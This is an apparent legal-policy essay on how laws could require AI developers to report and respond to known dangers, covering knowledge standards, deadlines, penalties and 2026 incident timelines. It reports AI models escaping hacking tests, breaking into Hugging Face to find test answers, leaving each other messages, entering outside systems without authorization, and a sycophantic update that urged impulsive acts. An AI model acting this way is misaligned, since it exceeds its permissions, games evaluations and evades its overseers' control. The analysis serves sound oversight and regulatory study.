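Reporting need not be a heavy burden on deployers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a retailer or distributor of consumer products can report a hazard by telephoning the CPSC, or by writing to the manufacturer and sending the agency a copy. A retailer that hears of a hazard from the manufacturer must report it too, unless the manufacturer confirms that it has already done so. This rule would also suit the software company with the laboratory assistant, because it prevents each company in a chain from assuming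 that another has reported the hazard.

The developer should also have to warn the hosts and deployers it supplies, because they can't restrict a function they don't know is dangerous. The law should void any contract clause that stops a company from reporting a known danger. Tsalidis's bill would similarly void any clause that makes a deployer cover the developer's liability.

### Modified models and open weights

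Companies often adapt a model that somebody else developed, for example by training it further on medical records. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that this can create a danger, even unintentionally, by making the model more capable or weakening its original safeguards. The company adapting the model may know too little about the underlying model to recognize the danger, and the original developer can't predict every modification.

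Williams and colleagues compare three approaches: regulating the companies that modify models, requiring the original developers to limit the risks of modification, and relying on guidance and existing tort law. They expect duties on the original developers to be necessary. They would regulate the modifying companies only where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, because there are many of them and rules burden small firms most.

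That concern is less serious if the duty begins only when someone knows of the danger. A hobbyist who adapts a model and never learns that it has become dangerous would have no duty to act. But if the law treated the hobbyist as knowing whatever careful testing would have revealed, it would in effect require thousands of small firms to run biological tests they can't afford. The duty should therefore depend on actual knowledge for small firms that modify models.

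Open weights are a harder problem because the developer can't recall the copies. If the law required it to remove the danger completely, it would be in breach forever. It can stop offering the model for download and ask websites that host copies to take them down. Those websites can't delete copies people have already saved, but they can make the model much harder to find. They should have a duty to act once they know of the danger.

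A developer can do little after publishing a model's weights, so what it knew beforehand matters more. Tsalidis's bill would make a developer liable as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else had substantially altered the model and the alteration caused the harm. An alteration would not count as substantial if the developer "knew or should have known" that releasing the model would enable it. A developer that published weights knowing that users could easily remove the safeguards therefore could not use their removal as a defense.

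This would make some companies more reluctant to publish weights, which would hurt researchers and small businesses. But a company that already has the pathogen results should not publish that model's weights, and the duty to act should explicitly forbid it.

The table shows how a drafter could divide the duties.

| Who knows of the danger | Duty to report | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that runs the model | To the agency, with a warning to hosts and deployers | Restrict, repair or withdraw the model |
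| Developer that has published the weights | To the agency, with a warning to known hosts and deployers | Stop its own downloads and ask other sites to remove their copies |
| Company that modified the model | To the agency and the original developer | Restrict or withdraw its own version |
| Host that sells access or offers downloads | To the agency and the developer | Block the dangerous function or stop offering the model |
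| Host that only rents out computers | To the agency | Cut off the customer if the agency orders it |
| Deployer | To the agency and the developer | Suspend the affected use |
| Outside researcher | None | None |

### Actual knowledge and deliberate ignorance

The company in the pathogen case had actual knowledge, but an executive who expected bad news could try to avoid hearing it. American courts deal with this through the doctrine of willful blindness, which the U.S. Supreme Court applied to a patent dispute over deep fryers in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011).

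SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply a similar fryer to an American company. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him it had copied SEB's design. He found no relevant patent, and Pentalpha began selling the fryers.

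SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was leading others to infringe a patent. The Court held that willful blindness was enough, and that it has two parts:

1. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

Pentalpha met both requirements. The Court could see no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability". But it stressed that the test is narrow. A company is not willfully blind if it merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, which is recklessness, or if it should have known of the risk but didn't, which is negligence.

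Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that a legislature that wants to punish both should say so. He reasoned that a person can believe something is highly probable and still conclude that it is not true. He also doubted that the doctrine was needed, since avoiding the truth is often good evidence that someone already knew it. A drafter can meet Kennedy's objection by naming deliberate avoidance in the statute.

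An AI developer would be acting as Pentalpha did if it hired outside evaluators, withheld its own alarming early results from them and then relied on their clean report. That would probably be willful blindness. But a developer would not be willfully blind if it thought there was perhaps a 10 percent chance that its model was dangerous and decided that biological tests were too expensive, because it did not believe that the danger was highly probable. A law limited to actual knowledge and willful blindness would therefore let it skip the tests.

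### What a reasonable company would know

Consumer product law goes further, because its civil penalties also cover constructive knowledge. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, that includes what a reasonable person could have learned by checking with due care whether a statement was true.

Under the CPSC's rules, as under the EPA's chemical rule, a company has information once it reaches an employee able to appreciate its significance. The information should normally reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting within five working days. If the company also takes the 10 working days for investigating and the 24 hours for reporting, a hazard that a junior engineer notices should reach the agency within 16 working days, or a little over three weeks.

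Two details would be worth copying. The chief executive should sign a written report unless he or she has formally delegated the job, so a large company always has an identifiable person responsible for reporting. A full report must also include a chronology starting with the first information that led to it. A company that reports late therefore has to either hand over evidence of its own delay or leave out facts that the agency may later find.

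The statute also requires less of companies with less control. It normally treats each product involved in an unlawful sale as a separate offense, which can multiply the penalty. For some of these sales, this rule applies to a retailer only if it had actual knowledge of the violation or notice from the CPSC. AI law could make the same distinction by applying a constructive knowledge standard to developers of frontier models and an actual knowledge standard to most deployers.

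### Adding up what employees know

Sometimes no single employee knows of the danger, but several employees each know part of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer visited the same branch 31 times, each time handing a teller several checks and leaving with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of that size but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all."

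The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the instruction. It reasoned that large companies divide work into small pieces and could otherwise escape liability because no single employee knew all the facts. However, there was evidence that the head tellers knew about both the withdrawals and the duty to report them, so the case did not really depend on combining what different employees knew.

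In *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected combining different employees' knowledge to prove that a company defrauded the government. The company, SAIC, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material while it had business ties to other companies with an interest in the subject. The trial judge told the jury to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The appeals court threw out the fraud verdict and, quoting another court, objected to proving fraud from "scraps of innocent knowledge" held by people who might never have spoken to each other.

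The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. In the bank's case, the government also had to prove a willful failure to report. The jury could find this only if an employee acted willfully or the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference". The D.C. Circuit accepted that a company whose structure kept it from learning the truth might have been deliberately ignorant or reckless.

Suppose a developer's biology team knows that its model gives novices real help with a pathogen but believes that a filter blocks that help. The security team knows that the filter fails in several languages but assumes that the model can't do anything dangerous. Neither team knows of the danger, though what they know together reveals it. A careful developer would make sure that these two teams shared what they knew, so the law should treat this developer as knowing of the danger. It would be unfair to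 treat a developer as knowing of a danger that it could have seen only by combining a salesperson's offhand remark with a line in a log that nobody had reason to read.

### What should start the clock

The time limit for responding should start when someone who can understand the evidence receives it, rather than when the company reaches a conclusion. How this rule applies depends on the form of the evidence.

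Test results often have wide error bars. Suppose 15 of 50 novices complete a set of laboratory steps with a model's help, compared with 8 of 50 without it. The success rate rises from 16 to 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 2 to plus 30 percentage points. The developer could truthfully say that the result was not statistically significant. A larger test with 200 people in each group and the same success rates would shrink the interval to between 6 and 22 points, but running it could take months.

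A developer's time to respond should start running from the first result. The CPSC tells companies in its rules not to wait for "complete or accurate risk estimates", and Kennedy wrote in his dissent that "the law often permits probabilistic judgments to count as knowledge". The best estimate here is that the model nearly doubles a novice's chance of success. A developer that waited for certainty would leave the model unrestricted during the period when the developer had most reason to worry.

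One employee's memo should start the company's deadline to respond if its author or its reader can judge the danger. The author need not be senior. At General Motors, an engineer knew enough in 2006 to change the ignition switch, and the company would have had to act much sooner if the law had treated the engineer's knowledge as the company's. A rumor that a marketing employee repeats in an email should not count. For cases in between, an internal reporting channel like the one SB 53 requires would help, because it records the date the company received the warning.

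It is harder to decide when an outside researcher's warning should count as knowledge, because well-known developers probably receive many that are mistaken or too vague to check. The CPSC's rules require companies to evaluate information that includes complaints, results from independent laboratories and reports from other companies. An AI developer should have a few days to try to reproduce a problem, starting when it receives a warning detailed enough to let it do so. If it did nothing, the law would treat it as knowing what the attempt would have shown. The developer should have to publish an address for such warnings, so that it cannot claim that one went to the wrong inbox.

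An automated flag alone should not start the clock for responding. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A program that catches 99 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest would produce about 100,000 flags a day, of which about one in a thousand would be correct. No company could treat each flag as knowledge of a danger, but the flags do give it a reason to investigate. The clock should start when a reviewer confirms a pattern, or when a reasonable system of review would have confirmed it. Reviewers should look first at any sudden rise in one kind of flag, such as requests that defeat the same safeguard. Whether a company must act against a single flagged account is a separate question.

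These points suggest replacing paragraph 2 of the redraft with something like this:

> (2) A company knows of a danger once evidence that reasonably supports the conclusion that the danger exists reaches an officer, employee or contractor able to understand the significance of that evidence. A developer of a frontier model is also treated as knowing what it would have learned by carrying out the tests and monitoring this act requires, reasonably investigating a credible warning, and combining information that a reasonable developer would have combined. A company that deliberately avoids learning of a danger is treated as knowing of it.

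This covers contractors to avoid the gap the EPA's rule leaves for independent laboratories. The replacement suits corrective orders and civil penalties. Criminal liability should require actual knowledge or deliberate avoidance of it, which the food law rule for executives does not.

### The incentive not to look

The main objection to these laws is that punishing companies for what they know gives them a reason not to find out. Negligence law already faces the same objection.

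The objection is serious, partly because companies already have other reasons not to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, while much of the harm may fall on other people. There is also evidence that companies hide what they find. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes how companies that suffer cyberattacks, and their insurers, sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and hide the findings of investigations because they could be evidence of negligence. As a result, other companies don't learn how to prevent the next attack.

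The most direct reply is to make testing and monitoring mandatory, so that a developer gains nothing by skipping them. There is fairly good evidence that companies need such a requirement. *The Watchtower Imperative* reports that only 9 percent of AI-based medical tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for monitoring them after release, even though medicine is more heavily regulated than most uses of AI. There is much less evidence that a requirement would work for frontier models, because the European AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's testing duty only since August 2026. A developer could also run the required tests badly.

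Tsalidis's bill has two useful ideas for dealing with bad tests. First, a court would consider whether the testers had enough independence, expertise, time and access to the model. Second, developers would have to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years. If records were missing, the court could assume that they would have counted against the developer, which would make it riskier to write less down.

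Constructive knowledge, the second reply, is well established in product safety law, but the precedents support using it for AI less strongly than they appear to. Spectrum could not stop customers from complaining about broken coffeepot handles, so it received the evidence whether or not it wanted to. Evidence about a model's biological abilities may not exist until somebody pays for a test. A court would then have to decide what a test that nobody ran would have shown. It could look at what comparable developers test for, as courts do when they ask whether an industry recognizes a workplace hazard. This comparison is weakest for the developer with the most advanced model, because nobody else has a model with the same abilities to test. Constructive knowledge is therefore better as a backup to mandatory testing than as a substitute.

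The third reply is to give credit to companies that look for dangers and report them early. Mukherjee and Chang cite the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, who argues that a company's liability should depend on how much it invests in monitoring and policing itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends making it easy to file voluntary, anonymized reports, but opposes blanket immunity for certified companies. This reply has the weakest evidence. The EPA's 1991 offer of capped penalties persuaded some companies to settle, but it did not lead DuPont to report its placenta data.

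Credit should reduce a company's penalty for failing to notice a danger earlier, but never its penalty for leaving a known danger in place. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models in January. One tests its model in March, reports the result and restricts the model on time, so it owes no penalty. The other never runs the required tests, which breaches the duty to test. After the deadline it also breaches the duty to act, because the law treats it as if it had the results. If its penalty is larger than what it saved by not testing, it has no financial reason to stay ignorant.

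## Setting the response, the deadline and the penalty

A company must respond once it knows of a danger or the law treats it as knowing. The redrafted clause leaves open what response is adequate, how long the company has and how large the penalty should be.

### What an AI company can do

The mildest response is to investigate, which protects nobody by itself. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study that classifies responses to AI incidents, counts investigations, apologies and stated plans as mitigation. That makes sense in a survey of how organizations react, but the company in the pathogen case could investigate, apologize and state a plan without making its model any safer.

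A warning would let a deployer switch off its laboratory assistant, though it does little against deliberate misuse.

The company can also add safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests or further training that makes the model refuse them. Both usually leave the dangerous capability in the model. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to dangers in released models, notes that a common training method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the capability. Safeguards also inconvenience honest users. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026 blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests, and the company sent blocked requests to an older model.

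If a filter isn't reliable enough, the company can restrict who uses the model or what it does. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the example of Google, which paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024. The best restriction depends on the danger. Limiting the number of requests slows a criminal who needs thousands of phishing emails, but somebody who wants help with a pathogen may need only a few answers. *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses controls on models in use, rates procedures for limiting access and suspending customers as ready to use against ordinary misuse but inadequate in the hardest cases, where users can train the model further themselves.

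Returning to an earlier model can be quick. On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off before the release, but the company went ahead because trial users liked the update. Returning to an earlier model works only if that model lacks the danger. If both versions give novices the same help with a pathogen, the company may have to withdraw both.

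Withdrawing a model ends the danger on the company's own servers, but not in copies of published weights. Stopping training goes further and suits dangers that arise during training and testing, such as agents that break out of their test environment, but it doesn't protect people from a model already on sale. After the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in mid-August it still had its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new internal rule. If monitoring shows a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

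OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Anthropic also paused some training (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue. Published policies don't constrain that choice much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer for promising to "pause development when necessary" without specifying what would make a pause necessary.

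A company can take these steps quickly only if it has prepared for them. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Language models can misread incident reports, and some of these systems may not have needed stopping. In cases such as fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring, the obstacle was usually that nobody had clear authority to stop the system. With robots, vehicles and autonomous agents, it was usually that the technical means were missing. A duty to act should therefore require a developer to maintain a working way to stop its model and to name the person authorized to do so.

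### What withdrawal costs

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT, and many users protested under the slogan #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes people who had spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks and built their work around it. Users also debated the notice period, the pace of the retirement and whether the replacements were ready, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). The backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

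These studies show that a replacement may lack what people relied on, even if it is better on paper. They don't show what the average user lost, because people who post protests are unlikely to be typical users. A company that withdraws a dangerous model also usually can't give users months of notice.

Shutting down a model could do much more harm at a hospital or a power company. O'Brien and colleagues warn that it could lead to deaths in some industries. They recommend that developers arrange fallback systems in advance and consider letting approved customers keep access. In the pathogen case, a hospital could keep using the model to summarize patient records while the public lost access. This is safe only if attackers can't take over the hospital's account.

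Fable 5 was an easier case. Forrester's *Total Recall*, a consultancy's analysis, concludes that businesses probably lost little because most had not yet built the model into their products. The government's order came three days after the release. The same order a year later could have broken thousands of products, and avoiding that disruption is a reason to act early.

### Three tests of an adequate response

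A court could require a reasonable response, meaning what a careful company would do, considering the cost. Following common practice is not enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 decision about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but the court still found a breach because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. Similarly, an AI developer could not defend a weak filter by showing that its competitors' filters were just as weak.

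A stricter test requires the developer to do whatever is feasible. In a 1981 case about cotton dust in textile mills, the U.S. Supreme Court read "feasible" in the workplace safety statute to mean capable of being done, so OSHA did not have to show that the benefits of its dust limits outweighed the costs. One advantage of this test is that nobody needs to estimate the probability of harm. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can always switch it off, so a literal feasibility test would require withdrawal for almost any danger. The law would have to limit the duty to measures that still let the developer offer a useful model, much as the majority did in *SeaWorld*.

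The third test requires the company to reduce the risk below a stated level. British safety regulators, for example, normally treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public. A fixed level protects people even when safety is expensive. However, regulators have no record of outbreaks caused with the help of AI comparable to the decades of accidents that let them estimate the risk of living near a chemical plant.

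The best test depends on how much the company has had time to learn. In the first days, when the probability of an attack is unknown, the company should restrict the dangerous function if that is feasible. Reasonableness is a better test for the lasting remedy, because by then the company can compare costs. A stated level can be used to decide when to lift the restriction, as long as it refers to what the model can do and not to the probability of an attack.

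For instance, the law could require evidence that the repaired model raises novices' success rate by less than five percentage points. If the success rate is 16 percent both with and without the model, the test needs more than 400 people in each group for the 95 percent confidence interval to exclude a five-point difference.

### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand, who also decided the tugboat case, expressed reasonableness as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was away. Hand reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

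The earlier estimate was a 0.5 percent chance each year of an outbreak that kills 20,000 people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, somewhat less than US agencies have used in recent years, L is $200 billion. Over two months P is about 0.083 percent, so the expected loss is about $167 million. If restricting the dangerous function for those two months would cost $50 million and prevent 90 percent of the loss, or $150 million, the formula requires the restriction. It would not require withdrawing the whole model if that cost $1 billion, because the cost would exceed the entire expected loss.

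The answer changes if careful experts disagree by a factor of 100.

| Chance of an outbreak each year | Expected loss over two months | Restrict the function for $50 million? | Withdraw the model for $1 billion, if no restriction works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 percent | $17 million | No | No |
| 0.5 percent | $167 million | Yes | No |
| 5 percent | $1.7 billion | Yes | Yes |

A court that found the three estimates equally credible should average them instead of choosing the middle one. The average is 1.85 percent a year, which gives an expected loss of about $617 million, nearly four times the middle figure. The highest estimate accounts for most of the average, so uncertainty about a catastrophe is usually a reason to do more. But the court should count only estimates backed by evidence, because otherwise anyone could justify any precaution by adding a more frightening estimate.

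A company doing its own calculation may also get a different answer from the public's. If it is worth $50 billion, it can't lose more than that. At the middle estimate, its own expected loss over two months is about $42 million, which is less than the $50 million cost of the restriction, so it saves money by not restricting. Van der Merwe and colleagues identify this problem with relying on damages for very large harms.

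The formula is therefore useful for checking a lasting remedy, but applying it should not delay the first response. If a two-month restriction costs $50 million, a two-day restriction costs less than $2 million at the same rate, and it gives the company time to find out which expert is closer to the truth.

### A staged timetable

A drafter could set a separate deadline for each of five steps in the response, because a single deadline would be too long for stopping the danger or too short for fixing it. The first four deadlines would run from when the evidence reaches someone able to understand it.

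| Step | Proposed limit | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | 48 hours | EU consumer products: "immediately", with no number of hours |
| Notify | 72 hours, or 24 if the danger is imminent | New York's AI law: 72 hours; California's: 15 days, or 24 hours if imminent |
| Investigate | 10 working days | US consumer products: normally 10 working days |
| Correct | 30 days | EU high-risk AI: at most 15 working days after an authority's order |
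| Verify | Before lifting the restriction | No complete rule in the 40 AI instruments that Perez surveyed |

Containment is a temporary measure, such as switching off the model's help with laboratory work. If the pathogen results reached the safety team on March 2, the developer would have to contain the danger by March 4, notify the agency by March 5, finish investigating by March 16, and correct the problem by April 1.

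The 48-hour limit is shorter than those in most statutes, but OpenAI has shown that a company can meet it. It changed GPT-4o's instructions on the day it recognized the problem and had restored the old version about two days later. It is less certain that 30 days is enough for a correction. Anthropic built and tested its new Fable 5 safeguard within 18 days of the government's order, but it was fixing a narrow weakness. If the developer has to retrain a model, the agency should be able to extend the deadline for as long as the containment works.

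A sudden stop can also do damage. Perez compares AI with a process plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Similarly, stopping an AI agent halfway through updating a hospital's records might leave them in a worse state than before. The law should allow a slower shutdown if the company can show that it is safer.

Some dangers need a faster response than the table requires. Anthropic has proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

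- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many harmful tasks it works for
- how easily somebody could turn it into an attack
- how easily others could find it

The agency could use a similar scale to set shorter deadlines for the worst cases. Anthropic counts other AI models among the existing tools, but the agency should leave them out, as California's exclusion for public information does.

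Verification should include an attempt to defeat the remedy, preferably by someone outside the company. Tesla's recall of Autopilot shows that a company can install a fix on time and still leave regulators unsure that it works.

### Records, good faith and responses that fail

The company should record when each piece of evidence arrived, who saw it, which responses the company considered, why it chose one and how it tested the result. Otherwise a court will have to reconstruct the decision after learning the outcome, which can greatly change how people judge it. In a 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, about three-quarters of the people who judged a flood risk in advance thought it too small to justify a further precaution, but most of those who were told that a flood had followed thought it negligent to have gone without that precaution.

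Good records also help a careful company defend itself. Kierans and colleagues cite research in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation can significantly reduce a nuclear operator's liability. Courts have decided few cases about frontier AI, so it is only a guess that they would treat AI developers the same way.

Suppose the developer in the pathogen case restricts the function within two days, tells the agency, and has independent experts test a new filter. In June, someone gets past the filter by a method that none of them had thought of, and people die. A court should ask what a careful company would have done with the evidence available in March. If the response met that standard, the developer did not violate the duty to act. But the duty begins again when the developer learns of the bypass, and the developer would have much less excuse for relying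 on a similar filter again.

The developer might still have to compensate the victims. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm regardless of fault. A legislature could adopt both this rule and a duty to respond to known dangers, since a company can owe compensation without breaking a duty to act. The model bill alone would not have helped in the pathogen case before May, because it applies only after a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths.

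Good faith should reduce the penalty, but the company should still have to fix the danger. A company that followed the agency's guidance should not be fined for doing so, even if the guidance was wrong, but it should have to change its practices when the agency changes the guidance. A sincere belief that a filter works should reduce the penalty only if the company tested the filter. Compliance should not block victims' claims either. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts usually treat following regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, and a drafter has no strong reason to change that.

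### How large the fine must be

Suppose that a company gains $200 million by leaving a dangerous model unrestricted for two months, and that the authorities punish one in four such breaches. A fine then costs the company, on average, a quarter of its amount, so it must exceed $800 million to deter a company that cares only about money. A $200 million fine would cancel the gain only when the company was caught, and delay would still earn it $150 million on average.

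Existing penalties are nowhere near this, except in the EU. On the same assumption about enforcement:

- California's maximum of $1 million deters only delays worth less than $250,000.
- The Future of Life Institute's model bill has a limit of $5 million per violation, which deters delays worth less than $1.25 million. The bill lifts the limit for harm to critical infrastructure.
- The $17.15 million maximum for a related series of violations in US product safety law deters delays worth less than about $4.3 million.
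- The EU's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide revenue reaches $800 million only if the company's revenue is above about $26.7 billion.

Daily penalties would also have to be large. Over 60 days, $800 million comes to more than $13 million a day.

In its June framework, Anthropic recommended penalties that scale with worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. This is much better than a fixed cap, but revenue only roughly reflects what a company gains from delay. A young company with little revenue might gain a lot of market value by keeping its only model on sale. The law should set the maximum penalty at a share of revenue or a multiple of the gain, whichever is higher. Twice the gain, as in the criminal statute that applied to Gree, is enough to deter delay only if the authorities punish more than half of all breaches.

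It may be easier to catch more companies than to collect such fines. If the authorities punished four in five breaches, a fine just above $250 million would be enough. Whistleblower protection and compulsory records make smaller fines workable by helping the authorities find breaches.

Nobody knows how much a delay hurts a frontier developer. When Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet the company's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors do not always punish caution, though one day's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks is weak evidence of a delay's overall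 effect.

Very large fines can also frighten companies into restricting harmless functions. The maximum fine should apply to a company that knowingly fails to contain or report a danger. A company that contains and reports the danger on time but misjudges the permanent fix should face a much smaller penalty.

### Individuals, court orders and private suits

Shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine, and the executive who chose to delay may have left by the time the company pays it. Personal liability is harder to treat as a business expense. Anthropic's framework would require each developer to identify the officer primarily accountable for its safety policy. A law imposing a duty to act could make that officer responsible for the timetable, fine them for knowingly missing a deadline, and forbid the company to reimburse them. This is fair only if the officer can restrict a model without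 anyone else's permission. Otherwise the company could appoint somebody without that power to take the blame. The Future of Life Institute's bill excludes board members who have no day-to-day authority over the models, and the same limit would be sensible here.

While the danger continues, an injunction is more useful than a fine because it can order the company to act. The agency should be able to seek one without showing that anyone has been hurt. For emergencies, Anthropic's framework suggests a provisional remedy that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. This would let the agency act within hours and still give the company a prompt hearing.

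Private lawsuits work badly before anyone has been harmed. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people cannot get damages in federal court for a risk of future harm alone, although they can seek an injunction if the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial. Many environmental statutes let citizens sue polluters, but often only after 60 days' notice, which would have used up the two months in the pathogen case. Few citizens would have known about the test results anyway.

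After an injury, victims have a much better claim to sue. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and the AI statute should confirm that they may treat violations of it the same way. This would raise the expected cost of delay without requiring the agency to bring more cases.

### Too many reports

Heavy penalties for silence give companies a reason to report everything. Banks are the best-known example. Financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports with the US Treasury in fiscal year 2023. In an earlier survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4 percent of banks' reports. The economist Előd Takáts argued in 2011 that excessive fines lead banks to report transactions that are less suspicious, so investigators can no longer pick out the important ones.

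AI developers are much less likely to overwhelm an agency, because there are few of them. If 20 frontier developers each filed a report every week, the agency would receive 1,040 a year. That is about twice the average number of hazard reports the CPSC received each year in the decade before 2016. An agency with biologists and security experts could read them all.

Deployers could overwhelm the agency if thousands of them reported every strange answer from a chatbot. They should be able to report through the developer, which could combine reports of the same problem before sending them to the agency. The agency should also publish examples of what not to report. Requiring companies to contain a danger as well as report it would discourage trivial reports, but it might also tempt a company to keep quiet about a serious danger in a profitable function.

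### Reports as evidence

Companies also fear that plaintiffs and prosecutors will use their reports against them. Under product safety law, a report is not an admission, but a jury may still read it. Federal highway law goes further. Information that states compile to identify dangerous roads for a federal safety program can't be used in lawsuits over accidents. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this protection but ruled that it did not cover accident reports that a sheriff's office had collected and held for its own purposes.

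An AI law could make the same distinction by keeping the report out of victims' lawsuits while leaving the original test results and emails available. If those were protected too, a company could hide its most damaging evidence by attaching it to a report. Victims would lose a convenient summary but could still use the originals to prove what the company knew.

A developer's response to a danger can also become evidence that the developer was negligent. Federal courts do not let a plaintiff prove negligence by showing that the defendant made its product safer after the injury, but this rule does not cover restrictions imposed before the injury. A drafter should extend the rule to containment measures taken before an injury, so that a company does not hesitate to restrict a model for fear of appearing to admit fault.

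The agency, however, must be able to use the report to enforce the duty. The Federal Aviation Administration has a reasonable compromise. It generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within 10 days, but not for a deliberate violation or a crime. An AI law could likewise waive the penalty for releasing a dangerous model by mistake if the developer reports the danger, but not the penalty for leaving the model unchanged.

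## Two kinds of case worked through

The pathogen case is invented, so its facts are clearer than those of most real events. In 2026, several companies found that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. Two mass shootings, one in Canada and one in Florida, also led people to ask what OpenAI should have done about conversations on ChatGPT.

### Models that broke out of their tests

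Developers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a practice target in a closed environment, usually with the model's safeguards off. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that some of its models got out of such a test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for the answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, along with GPT-5.6 Sol.

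Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later. Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident.

The timeline below draws on these accounts, on OpenAI's later technical report and on Anthropic's September assessment of its incidents.

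| Date in 2026 | Company | What it knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | Anthropic | Nothing, although its models had entered outside systems from January on | Kept testing |
| Around May 26 | OpenAI | One team saw forbidden internet access and agents leaving each other messages | The messages continued |
| June 27 | OpenAI | After a security alert, responders traced suspicious activity to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
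| July 5–7 | OpenAI | Agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, closed the gaps it had found and restarted hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | OpenAI | Nothing of the new escape or the break-in at Hugging Face | Kept testing |
| July 16–17 | OpenAI | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI | New alerts, then evidence on July 20 that its models were involved | Stopped the tests, told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |
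| July 23–30 | Anthropic | The first signs on July 23 and all three incidents by July 24 | Stopped its hacking tests on July 23, contacted the three organizations on July 27 and told the public on July 30 |
| August to September 9 | Anthropic | A fourth incident, dating from January | Told those affected and published a fuller assessment |

### What a duty to act would have changed

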